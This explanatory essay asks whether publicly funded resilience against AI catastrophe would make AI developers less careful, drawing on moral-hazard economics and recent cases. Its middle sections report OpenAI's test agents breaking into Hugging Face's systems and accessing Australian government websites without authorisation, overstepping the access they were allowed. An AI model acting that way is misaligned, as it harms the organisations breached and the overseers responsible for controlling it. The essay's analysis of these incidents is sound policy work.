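# Implicit public backstops and moral hazard: would publicly funded resilience against AI catastrophe encourage riskier AI development?

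## What an implicit guarantee is and why it can encourage risk

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss. The term comes from insurance, but economists also use it when governments rescue banks or rebuild flooded towns, whether or not anyone has bought a policy. A backstop is any arrangement in which the public absorbs or reduces losses that a private party would otherwise bear or cause. As AI systems have become more capable, people have begun to propose a public backstop against the accidents and attacks these systems might make possible. Such a backstop might make the companies building them less careful.

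Suppose a government pays for laboratories that watch for new pathogens, stronger computer security at hospitals and power companies, and emergency teams that respond when AI causes harm. In one such proposal, a contributor to Small Wars Journal (2026) argued that the United States should strengthen its civil defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks, engineered pandemics and drone strikes on critical infrastructure. Now suppose a company has built a powerful new AI model and must decide how long to test it before release. Testing costs money and takes time, which a competitor may use to get ahead. The company's care is everything it spends or gives up, including speed, to make an accident less likely. The question is whether the company will take less care because it knows the public defences exist.

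### Explicit and implicit guarantees

In a simple case of moral hazard, a cyclist insures a bicycle for its full value and then stops carrying a heavy lock. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several ways insurers can deal with this problem: they can leave part of the loss with the customer, charge riskier customers more, monitor what customers do, or refuse to cover anyone who ignores their safety rules. All of these depend on a contract, and a public backstop may not have one.

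An explicit guarantee is a backstop written into law or contract, and the guarantor can charge for it and attach conditions. With deposit insurance, for example, a saver whose bank fails gets the money back up to a legal limit, and so has little reason to study the bank's accounts before choosing it. An implicit guarantee is a backstop that no law promises but that people expect because refusing help in a crisis would do too much harm. Parents who say they will never pay off their adult son's credit card have still given him an implicit guarantee if he doesn't believe them.

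Lacker (2015), in *Creating the Richmond Fed's Bailout Barometer*, wrote that some of these expectations developed after governments had bailed out firms or markets. Others attach to a particular institution. The federal budget treated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large American mortgage companies, as private firms until the government took control of them. Yet CBO, the budget office of the US Congress, notes that many people at the time believed the government would cover their losses. Marshall, Pellerin and Walter (2017), in *Bailout Barometer*, estimated that explicit and implicit protection together covered 60 percent of the financial sector's liabilities at the end of 2016. The implicit part of that figure depends on the researchers' judgment of what people would infer from past government actions and statements, so it is less certain than a count of insured deposits would be.

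An implicit guarantee usually encourages risk through a firm's lenders, rather than through a manager who plans on a bailout. Lenders normally charge a risky firm more or refuse to lend to it, which makes risk expensive long before anything goes wrong. A lender who expects the government to step in has less reason to do either. Marshall and her colleagues write that protected creditors will "overfund risky activities". The manager may then take more risk because borrowing is cheap, without ever thinking about a rescue. The effect is strongest for firms that are too big to fail, meaning firms whose collapse would do so much damage that people expect a government to rescue them.

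Money and Banking points out that insurance without a matching fee in advance gives people an incentive to take risks that make a future crisis more likely. A government can charge for an explicit guarantee, though it may charge too little. Charging for an implicit one is much harder, because the government would have to acknowledge a promise it denies having made.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

A government can end up giving a guarantee that it never meant to give. The standard explanation goes back to the economist James Buchanan's 1975 essay "The Samaritan's Dilemma", which seems to be the first use of the expression, according to a history of the idea in ProMarket.

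Buchanan imagined a Samaritan who can give money or withhold it, and a recipient who can work or not work. The Samaritan wants her gift to lead the recipient to work, but if he doesn't, she would still rather pay than watch him starve. Because she will pay either way, he takes the money and stays idle. Buchanan thought that if she refused to pay, the recipient would eventually work, and she could then help him on better terms. But refusing hurts her now, and the benefit comes later. Buchanan called the willingness to refuse anyway strategic courage, and he thought modern people were too "soft" to have much of it.

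*Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, a later paper that adds altruism to Buchanan's original model, shows that the dilemma arises only if the Samaritan wants to help but also dislikes helping someone who makes no effort in return. If she were happy to pay regardless, she would bear the expense without facing a dilemma. Governments face the dilemma because they want to relieve suffering and also want people to prevent avoidable losses.

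Disaster relief is the usual example. A writer at the Cato Institute says policymakers must choose between giving aid after a catastrophe and withholding it so that people in dangerous places will buy insurance and take precautions. To withhold aid, politicians would have to commit to doing so in advance and then keep their word while the public looked at pictures of the victims.

Charity hazard is the moral hazard that arises when people expect free public help after a disaster. For example, a homeowner near the coast might skip flood insurance because the government will probably pay for repairs. *Flood Insurance Market Penetration and Expectations of Disaster Assistance* (Landry, Turner and Petrolia, 2021) traces the term to a 2000 study by Browne and Hoyt. It also points out that skipping the insurance may be rational for someone who sees government aid as a substitute.

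AI differs from these cases in an important way, because the people who need help are mostly not the ones who took too little care. The idle recipient and the uninsured homeowner need help after being careless themselves. If an AI model helps someone shut down a power grid, most of the people who lose power had no part in deciding how long to test the model. A government that refused to help them would be punishing the wrong people. Society relies mainly on the courts to make the developer bear the loss, since they can order a company to pay for the harm it has caused.

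That works only as long as the company can pay. A party is judgment-proof if it can't pay in full for the harm it might cause, so liability beyond the value of its assets doesn't deter it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets. This person will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, since they lose $30,000 either way. Companies can be in the same position. Shavell imagines an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses because the utility has only a hundred million dollars to lose.

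Judgment-proofness and charity hazard are easy to confuse because in both cases a careless party bears only part of the losses from its carelessness. But judgment-proofness comes from insolvency, so it would exist even if every politician had Buchanan's strategic courage to refuse aid.

### Three things a backstop can do

A public backstop can rescue the firm, as when a government props up a failing bank. It can also compensate the victims, as disaster grants do, or reduce the harm itself, as a fire brigade does. Trout applies the concept of charity hazard to AI developers and counts all three as forms of it, but they affect a developer's choices differently.

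Suppose an accident would cause $10 billion of damage, and three more months of testing would cut the chance of it from 2 percent to 1 percent. The testing would cost the developer $60 million and prevent $100 million of expected damage (1 percent of $10 billion). A developer that had to pay for all of the damage would therefore do the testing.

Suppose everyone expects the government to rescue the developer by covering half of its bill after an accident. Testing still prevents $100 million of expected damage, but it now saves the developer only $50 million, which is less than the tests cost. The developer therefore skips the tests, which is moral hazard in its simplest form, and society is $40 million worse off on average.

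Compensating the victims has the same result if public money replaces what the developer would have owed. The developer's financial incentives don't change if the government pays the victims and then recovers the money from the developer, or if the developer was judgment-proof and would never have paid that part of the bill. What happens in practice probably varies. Trout briefly looked at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010 and found that government charity was quite limited, although the companies responsible did rely on public emergency services and funds.

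Now suppose that public defences cut the damage from $10 billion to $5 billion, and the developer must still pay for all of it. The testing would prevent only $50 million of expected damage but still cost $60 million, so the developer skips it. Someone adding up the costs for society as a whole would skip it too. A developer taking less care after the defences go up therefore does not by itself show that it has pushed its losses onto anyone else.

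The public may still feel that it got a poor deal. With the extra testing and no defences, the expected damage was 1 percent of $10 billion, or $100 million. With the defences and no extra testing, it is 2 percent of $5 billion, which is also $100 million. Taxpayers have paid for the defences, but the expected damage is unchanged and the developer has saved $60 million. Other numbers would divide the gain differently, and with some the developer would keep doing the extra testing.

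Because bank bailouts mainly rescue firms, while resilience against AI catastrophe mainly reduces harm, the lessons of the banking crisis do not transfer directly to AI. This difference also explains much of the disagreement about whether public resilience would make developers careless.

The word "backstop" can obscure the difference between protecting a company from financial loss and protecting the public from a catastrophe. In November 2025, Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, expected the federal government to provide a "backstop" so that the company could finance its data centers. On a podcast the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the government "the insurer of last resort", given how large he expected AI's economic impact to be. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025), Altman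 then wrote: "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers." The guarantee Altman disclaimed would have protected the company and its lenders from a bad investment. It would not help stop a pandemic, and a better-defended hospital network would not rescue a company that can't repay its loans.

### What counts as resilience against AI

Societal resilience is society's capacity to withstand, contain and recover from harm, as distinct from limits on the AI systems themselves. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes adaptation from measures that change what an AI can do or who can use it, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or releasing it only to selected users. Adaptation changes the rest of society so that a given AI causes less harm. The paper defines resilience as the capacity to keep adapting as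 new risks appear. It compares the difference between limiting AI and adapting to it with the difference in climate policy between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world.

Governments can try to prevent terrorists from attempting an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, for example by agreeing to track down and prosecute such groups across borders. They can make an attempt more likely to fail by using AI to find and patch weaknesses in the grid's software before an attacker does. If the power goes out anyway, backup generators keep hospitals running, and engineers who have practised restarting the grid can restore power sooner. Early detection of a new pathogen would belong with these last measures, since it gives people more time to contain an outbreak that has already begun.

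The boundary between resilience and compensation is a little blurred. Bernardi and colleagues also include compensation schemes among their remedies for a cyberattack, which spread the cost of the harm without preventing any of it. Not all resilience comes from the state, either. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) sets out options for individuals, firms and infrastructure operators as well as governments. A hospital that buys its own generator makes society more resilient at no cost to the taxpayer, and only publicly funded resilience raises the question of a guarantee.

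Bernardi and colleagues want more of this work partly because limits on AI systems get harder to enforce as more people become able to build them. They cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. Users can also cheaply strip the safeguards from some models, and other models can be stolen. So resilience protects at least partly against harm that the leading developers could not prevent, however careful they were.

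There are three main answers to the question of how publicly funded resilience would affect those developers:

- It is a guarantee, because developers and their investors will come to count on the public to contain the damage and will take less care.
- It is not a guarantee, because it protects the public and does nothing to pay a developer's debts or save it from failure.
- It is a guarantee unless developers pay for it, preferably through a risk-priced premium, which is a charge that rises and falls with the danger each developer poses.

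## The case that public resilience works as a guarantee for AI developers

The case for calling public resilience a guarantee does not depend on any AI company planning to cause a disaster and leave others with the bill. It rests on three more modest premises:

1. If AI caused or enabled a large enough disaster, the government would have to respond, whoever was at fault.
2. Developers do not pay for that response in advance.
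3. Developers and their investors expect the government to respond, and they don't expect to pay for it.

If all three are true, developers will take less care than they would if they faced the full cost of an accident, so public resilience will lower total risk by less than it seems to.

To see how much less, suppose a government builds defences that would halve the damage from any AI accident. If developers carry on as before, the expected damage also halves. But if they respond by testing less, and accidents become one and a half times as likely, the expected damage falls by only a quarter. If accidents become twice as likely, as in the earlier testing example, the defences achieve nothing, and beyond that point they make things worse. So developers would have to become a lot more careless before defences this good stopped being useful. The argument gives a reason to expect less from resilience,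 but it doesn't show that governments shouldn't build it.

### Trout's two conditions

Trout gives the most detailed version of the argument in an article on insurance, where he applies the idea of charity hazard to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. He recommends that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, so his industry could gain from such a rule. He states that his employer did not fund the research.

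Trout starts from the Samaritan's dilemma and adds that governments often fail to charge anyone for the help they can't credibly refuse. He thinks at least two conditions must hold for the problem to arise in frontier AI. The possible disasters must be large enough to trigger an emergency response, and the government must see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that it would prop the industry up afterwards.

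Trout considers the condition about size "certainly satisfied" until experts can rule out more of the catastrophes they warn about. These include criminals using AI to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. They also include AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, causing mass deaths or the failure of critical infrastructure. Criminals could direct the agents to do this, or law-abiding operators could lose control of them. The condition concerns how bad an accident could be, so judging it requires no estimate of how likely one is. It is also hard to dispute, because a government facing a new epidemic would try to contain it long before anyone knew whether an AI model had helped to create the pathogen.

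He is more cautious about the industry's importance, and says only that this condition seems "more and more likely" to hold. His evidence is that American administrations of both parties increasingly treat AI as critical. He cites an article on Vice President JD Vance's plans for AI and a *New York Times* interview with Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI. These sources show that officials value the industry, but a government could do so and still let one company fail. A failed bank can bring down the banks that lent to it. If an AI developer failed, its competitors might hire its staff and take over its customers, although a developer with enough debt could hurt its lenders too.

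Whether the government would rescue a particular developer matters because bankruptcy can cost a firm's owners more than its current assets. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the owners also lose the firm's future profits. When an accident is the main bankruptcy risk, fear of losing those profits can make the firm very careful, sometimes more than is best for society. The firm spends too little on safety when weak profits are the greater risk, because every precaution brings it closer to bankruptcy. Owners who expect the government to keep the firm going after a disaster have less reason to fear an accident.

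### Costs that move to the public without a bailout

Trout thinks charity hazard can arise even if the government does not save a bankrupt firm. If public emergency teams contain the damage and the government pays relief to the victims, the firm that caused the harm has shifted those costs to the public, even if it receives no money. Favourable loans or contracts that help a critical industry recover would also be subsidies. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, so after a larger disaster even a well-insured developer might leave much of the relief to the government.

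This is the strongest part of Trout's case and the most relevant to resilience. He presents both of his conditions as necessary, but a government would restore electricity or treat the sick after any disaster it couldn't ignore, even if it didn't think the AI company was important.

The point about containment also changes the earlier example, which treated the emergency response as free. In that example, public defences cut the damage from an accident to $5 billion, and skipping the $60 million of extra testing made sense for society as well as for the developer.

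Suppose instead that the government must spend $2 billion on containment each time an accident happens. An accident now costs society $7 billion, of which the developer owes only $5 billion. The testing, which lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, would save society $70 million on average, more than its $60 million cost. It would save the developer only $50 million, so the developer skips it, and society is $10 million worse off. The developer ignores the $2 billion because the government will pay it, even though nobody has bailed the developer out or paid any of its debts.

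The gap comes only from spending that the accident triggers. A government pays to keep its laboratories staffed and its response teams trained whether or not the accident happens, so those costs don't affect the value of preventing it. The gap disappears if the government recovers the $2 billion from the developer afterwards. Governments can sometimes do this when it is clear who caused a disaster and that party has the money.

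### Who paid after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The harm was tiny compared with the disasters Trout has in mind, but the case is real and has an identifiable developer and victim.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own staff removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials that the agents could have used. They also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the breach to law enforcement. The company advised users to replace their access tokens. It found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models or datasets on its site. It did not say how much the response had cost.

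At that point Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI revealed its models' involvement on July 21 and contributed to Hugging Face's later post-mortem, according to Fortune (2026).

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then asked OpenAI for full records of the agents' actions and for $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build cyber defences. By July 27 OpenAI had agreed to neither, as Constantin reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026), and there seems to have been no public agreement since. Delangue wanted the computing power for shared defences rather than to cover his company's repair costs, so it would not have been compensation in the usual sense.

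In September, a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued over the breach, asking a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing computer systems without authorisation. The group is not seeking damages and Hugging Face is not a party, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). The group cites a California law under which a company can't defend itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own. That could make it easier to hold a developer liable, but someone who suffered a loss would still have to sue to recover it. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit."

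OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyber defence in early September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes the commitment as subsidised access to OpenAI's own security tools, along with training and technical support, for organisations that provide essential services, such as water utilities, electric grid operators and community banks. A developer is therefore paying for some resilience, but the commitment does not reimburse Hugging Face. OpenAI also chose the amount itself, so the contribution does not automatically rise when its models become more dangerous.

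As far as the public record shows, Hugging Face bore most of the cost of response and repair, and nobody compensated it. This supports the worry that developers don't always pay for the harm they cause, but it is weaker evidence of a public guarantee, because most of the cost fell on a private company rather than on taxpayers. OpenAI also wasn't judgment-proof. A company that can commit $1 billion in discounted tools and support could presumably have paid for the repairs, but Hugging Face did not sue.

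There is also no sign that OpenAI took less care because it was counting on public help. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had seen warning signs in late May and let the testing continue, according to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026). That looks like too little care, but misjudgment or pressure from competitors could explain it just as well. After the breach, OpenAI became more cautious in at least one respect. In August it said it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, The Straits Times reported. For a company in a race, the lost time may have been more expensive than Hugging Face's repairs.

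### When a disaster brings a backlash

OpenAI's models had also accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June 2026, as the company acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said officials learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). OpenAI apologised and offered to fund improvements to Australia's cyber defences.

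The government did not treat OpenAI as a company to protect. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), examined how the government had handled the incident. It called for regulation with "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct" and asked the government to consider requiring AI companies to report safety incidents by a deadline. The government now plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

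Trout recognises that this kind of reaction weakens his argument, because charity hazard becomes less likely as the chance of a regulatory backlash instead of a bailout rises. His example is the nuclear industry, where accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 brought public anger and tighter regulation. After Fukushima, Japan shut nearly all of its reactors for several years. An AI developer that expects similar treatment has a strong reason to avoid an accident, even if the public would pay to clean it up.

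But a backlash rules out only some kinds of help. A government furious with a developer is unlikely to offer it cheap loans, but it will still try to contain the damage and look after the victims. The Australian officials recommended tougher treatment of AI companies and also urged the government to use more AI in its own cyber defences. So the prospect of a backlash is a good objection to the claim that governments will rescue AI companies, but a weaker one to the claim that the public will bear the cost of containment.

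A backlash may also punish the wrong companies. Suppose an accident leads to new rules that cost each of five developers $1 billion. The developer that caused the accident bears only $1 billion of the $5 billion total. Trout shares this worry and expects developers to cut corners when most of the damage to the industry's reputation will fall on their competitors. Penalties aimed at the developer responsible would give it a better incentive than rules that burden everyone equally, and the Australian plan could do this if its penalties are large enough.

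### What developers expect from governments

No study has measured what AI developers or their investors expect governments to do after a disaster. The third premise therefore rests on an analogy with banks and uninsured homeowners. Lenders to large banks can judge from past bailouts, but investors in AI companies have much less evidence. The industry had not had a major accident when Trout was writing. OpenAI's 2025 remarks about a federal backstop concerned data center financing, so they are little evidence of what the company would expect after a catastrophe.

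Trout's account of the people who run AI companies weakens the analogy. He describes startup founders as famously optimistic and overconfident, and suspects that the company building the most powerful agents fastest will also underestimate the danger most. A company that hardly thinks about a disaster isn't relying on the government to deal with one, and would probably be just as careless if the government promised to do nothing. Trout also thinks psychological quirks have probably kept the pricing problems in American flood insurance from causing much moral hazard.

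Trout writes mainly about help that arrives after a disaster and does not discuss what else his argument would require if applied to standing defences. A developer would also have to know that the government had improved its pathogen monitoring or the security of its power grid, believe that the improvements would work, and let that belief affect how long it tested a model. This is plausible for a company that employs people to assess catastrophic risks, but there is currently no evidence that it happens.

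Trout calls for research into how often governments provide this kind of help when it is clear who caused a disaster. That would test whether developers have good reason to expect it. Researchers would need evidence from inside the companies to find out whether developers do expect it and whether it changes what they do. Such evidence could include records showing that a company cited public defences when it decided to shorten its safety tests.

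## The case that resilience is not a guarantee

People who want governments to spend more on resilience usually expect dangerous AI to become widely available however careful the leading developers are. They want the public to have some protection when that happens.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against strict government limits on which AI models companies may release. Governments can slow the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan think publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by "at most a few months". If limits can delay the spread of AI capabilities by only a few months, society needs defences that still work afterwards. They want security experts to use AI to look for weaknesses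 in hospitals, schools and power grids, and they want better screening of orders for synthetic biological material.

Bernardi and colleagues agree that limits on models will become harder to enforce but still consider them crucial. Their main worry about their paper is that readers will take it as a reason to do less about the models themselves. They add that successful adaptation should not leave developers free to make risky deployment decisions. To help prevent this, they recommend that outside experts scrutinise the most important development and release decisions.

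Jackson, a researcher at the think tank RAND, treats resilience as a way for a country to compete. He expects accidents to become a normal consequence of using AI, so the country that builds the most advanced system first may not gain the most in the long run. In his hypothetical example, a country gets advanced AI later than its rival but keeps its accident costs 5 percent lower and eventually overtakes the rival. Jackson still thinks prevention is necessary, but not sufficient.

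All of these writers reject replacing care with resilience, but some expect resilience to change how people behave. Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation could make it safer to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Jackson lists among the benefits of resilience measures that they "support national racing to increasingly advanced AI capability". Someone worried about moral hazard would predict the same behaviour but consider it harmful.

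They may both be right. If defences reduce the damage from an accident, a country can sensibly develop AI faster, just as a driver can go faster on a road with a crash barrier. A country that pays for its own defences and gains from the extra speed isn't making anyone else pay. But within the country, taxpayers pay for the defences while developers decide how fast to go.

### Protecting bystanders rather than shareholders

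A bank bailout pays the bank's debts, whereas a hospital's backup generator keeps patients alive during a blackout but does nothing for the company whose AI model caused it. Implicit guarantees usually encourage risk through lenders, who charge less when they expect a rescue. Lenders to an AI company have no claim on the generator, so it gives them no reason to charge less. Even guarantees that protect a firm can sometimes make it more cautious, according to some research on banks.

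But shareholders and lenders can still benefit when an accident does less damage. Suppose a developer has $8 billion in assets and owes its lenders $2 billion. An accident that causes $10 billion of damage would wipe out the shareholders, and the lenders would probably lose money too. If public defences cut the damage to $5 billion, the developer can compensate all the victims, repay its lenders and keep $1 billion, so the defences save the company even though nobody built them for that purpose.

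Lenders who understood this would charge the developer less. That wouldn't necessarily be a distortion, since the accident would do less harm. The defences also help with the judgment-proof problem, because the company can pay for all the damage that remains, whereas without them it couldn't pay for $2 billion of the damage. The remaining distortion is the one in the earlier example, where the government pays to contain each accident and never recovers the money from the developer.

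Resilience could also protect the industry from public backlash. Jackson warns that if a government seems to handle an AI incident badly, the backlash could set back the country's AI efforts. Fear of a backlash is one of the better reasons for a developer to be careful, so a government that contained accidents quickly might weaken that incentive. This effect is hard to avoid, because no one would want the government to respond badly just to keep developers careful.

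Some resilience proposals also go beyond protecting bystanders. Jackson suggests that governments could learn from how the United States managed terrorism risk after the September 2001 attacks, when it combined private insurance with a federal backstop for the largest losses. A similar scheme for AI would be an explicit guarantee, and its effect on developers would depend on whom it insured and what it charged.

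### Dangers that no single developer controls

Kapoor and Narayanan object that limits on AI releases burden the companies that make a tool rather than the criminals who misuse it. A careful developer can build a model that refuses to help someone plan a cyberattack, but that person may be able to download another company's model and remove its safeguards. Public defences would help protect against attacks planned with either model.

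This affects how much harm moral hazard could do. The earlier calculation assumed that developers' care affected every accident, so defences that halved the damage from each accident achieved nothing if developers became careless enough for accidents to double.

Suppose instead that developers' care affects only half of the expected damage, and that the other half comes from models and people they can't control. If the expected damage starts at $100 million, the defences reduce each half from $50 million to $25 million. If developers then become careless and double their accidents, their half returns to $50 million, but the total is only $75 million. They would have to triple their accidents to cancel out the benefit of the defences. If their care affected only a fifth of the damage, they would have to cause six times as many accidents.

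The best reply is that developers have more influence over these dangers than the argument implies. Someone has to decide to release an open-weight model. Developers' decisions affected what everyone else could download in two cases that Bernardi and colleagues mention. The French company Mistral released some models without safeguards so that users could test their own, and Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company made it available to researchers on request.

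A delay of a few months can also be valuable if defenders use it well. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release their most advanced models in stages so that society has more time to adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could help for the same reason. A developer that rushes a release may therefore take away time needed to prepare public defences.

Some of the danger comes from accidents rather than misuse. Better security at Hugging Face might have kept OpenAI's agents out, but so might more care at OpenAI. The argument from misuse is therefore much weaker for accidents inside a developer's own laboratory than for attacks by criminals who can choose among many models. Nobody knows how much of the total risk comes from each.

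### Fire brigades, electrical codes and safer cars

Defenders of resilience often note that society has adapted to dangerous technologies before. Wojciech Zaremba compares AI with fire and electricity in *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026). He co-founded OpenAI and now leads resilience work at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He describes how cities responded to fire with fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes. Electricity also caused fires and electrocutions after Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station began lighting Manhattan in 1882, but insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing and a national electrical code gradually made it safer.

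Cars are a similar case. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a short companion to the paper by Bernardi and colleagues, notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Manufacturers added seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones, which absorb the force of a crash. Governments enforced speed limits, and attitudes to drink-driving changed. If public protection inevitably made producers careless, one might expect cars and electrical equipment to have become more dangerous as that protection improved.

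These histories are encouraging, but most of them involve rules for producers as well as help for the public. Fire departments put out fires at public expense, but building codes also make builders pay for safer buildings. Electrical manufacturers have to make safer products to pass independent tests. The examples are therefore good evidence that resilience can work alongside requirements on companies, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if the public paid for the defences and companies faced no new requirements.

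They also can't show how careful the builders would have been without a fire department. Finding that out requires comparing places or periods with different levels of protection, which researchers have tried to do for levees and firefighting.

Zaremba sometimes takes the analogy too far. "There is no way to align fire," he told the journalist Alex Heath, and he said the same of electricity (Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*). Aligning an AI system means making it act as people intend. Nobody can do that to an electric current, but engineers did make wires and appliances much safer. Zaremba calls work on alignment critical in his essay, and model safety is one of the four areas his programme funds.

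### How much AI money has gone to resilience

If AI companies and their owners already pay for resilience, the public subsidizes them less. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that by December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to health research and AI resilience but hadn't said how quickly it would spend the money. The foundation had just awarded $40.5 million to more than 200 nonprofits, in grants separate from its resilience work.

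Six months later, Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. That is about 0.5% of the $25 billion, though an unknown share of the $25 billion will go to health research. The programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people, so some of the $130 million may pay for safer models rather than a more resilient society.

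The foundation's other programmes were similar in size or larger. Heath reported that it had announced $100 million for Alzheimer's research and $250 million for work on AI's economic effects. In September it added more than $125 million for health data, as Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced in *Public Data for Health*.

By early December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Those figures cover all of its programmes, and it's unclear how much of the money reached resilience projects. Most of the promised $25 billion has not yet been spent.

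The promise also depends on the value of OpenAI. At the end of 2025 the foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). An AI disaster that destroyed much of the company's value would shrink these holdings just when the public needed the money. The foundation could lose half of their value and still have more than three times the $25 billion. But it might have to sell shares in a falling market, and no law requires it to spend the money on victims or emergency teams.

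The foundation that controls OpenAI would lose a great deal if the company caused a disaster, so it has a financial reason to insist on care. But it would also gain if OpenAI beat its competitors, which could lead it to accept more risk.

OpenAI has committed $1 billion to cyber defence in the form of credit for its own products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. Daybreak is the company's set of AI tools for finding and fixing security flaws. OpenAI wants organisations to use the credit within six months, and says it will give priority to those with small security budgets (OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026)). It had earlier offered up to $1 million in free credit and other help to American states and water utilities after attacks on water systems.

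This could be very useful to a water utility with no security staff, but it probably costs OpenAI less than $1 billion. A $100 credit costs the company only what it spends on running the model and supporting the user, which is presumably less than $100. Some users may become paying customers when the credit runs out.

Governments already pay for some of these tools. OpenAI offers verified government bodies half-price access to Daybreak Blue, its version for everyday defensive work, and charges them the standard price for the more specialised Daybreak Red. A public agency may therefore pay an AI developer for protection against attacks that AI has made easier.

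OpenAI announced the $1 billion on the same day that it released GPT-6 Astra, a model it rates as "Critical" for cyber capability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. The company may have been paying to reduce a danger it was adding to, but helping to pay for the defences may also have made a risky release easier to justify. Telling these apart would require knowing whether OpenAI would have delayed the model without the commitment.

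Public spending is harder to add up. Bernardi and colleagues mention that the American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to get better at finding software flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's work on resilience "underwhelming" but don't give a figure for it. They blame a political system in which many agencies have to cooperate and many people can block a decision.

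Part of the difficulty is deciding how much resilience spending to attribute to AI. Jackson points out that better biosecurity also helps against natural diseases, so a government might fund the same laboratory even if AI didn't exist. Charging AI developers for the whole laboratory would be unfair, but a fair charge would include any extra capacity that AI makes necessary. Bernardi and colleagues cite a rough measure for climate policy, an OECD estimate that 27 percent of climate finance goes to adaptation. A similar estimate for AI would show how the private commitments compare with what taxpayers spend.

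Private funding therefore answers only part of the objection. It reduces what the public pays, but OpenAI and its foundation can change their minds, and gifts that don't rise with the danger give a developer little reason to take more care.

### Whether it is good that resilience costs developers nothing

Kapoor and Narayanan praise resilience because, unlike restrictions on releases, it "does not impose costs on AI companies". Defending hospitals better also avoids two other drawbacks of restrictions. Restrictions can keep useful tools from millions of law-abiding people in order to stop a few criminals, and they may require the government to take on new powers that are hard to give up.

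Still, someone has to pay for hospitals and utilities to fix their systems and for suppliers of biological materials to screen orders, and Kapoor and Narayanan want the government to provide funding. Even in their own account of how people made the internet safer, some of the work was improving browsers and operating systems, which would normally fall to the companies that make them.

They also describe restrictions on AI as "morally satisfying" because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risks. If those companies do create the risks, defences that cost them nothing look like a subsidy. Trout objects to such a subsidy when he writes about the public absorbing a developer's losses.

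The subsidy may affect whether a developer releases a model, as well as how carefully it tests the model. Suppose a new model would bring its developer and users $300 million in benefits but require society to spend $400 million on extra defences. Society would be $100 million better off without the model, but the developer releases it anyway because it doesn't pay for the defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan have a good answer if they are right about how quickly capabilities spread. Suppose another company would release an equally capable model six months later. Society would need the $400 million of defences anyway, and the first developer has only made it spend the money sooner. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, spending it six months early costs about $10 million. The model is then well worth releasing, and the developer's hidden subsidy is $10 million rather than $400 million.

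That answer assumes that the second company would arrive on schedule whatever the first one does, but a release can show competitors what is possible and push them to move faster. If each developer speeds up because it expects the others to, each can say that the defences would have been necessary anyway, even though together they have made those defences necessary years earlier. The estimate also assumes that the defences are ready in time. If they aren't, it should also count the attacks that an early release allows in the meantime.

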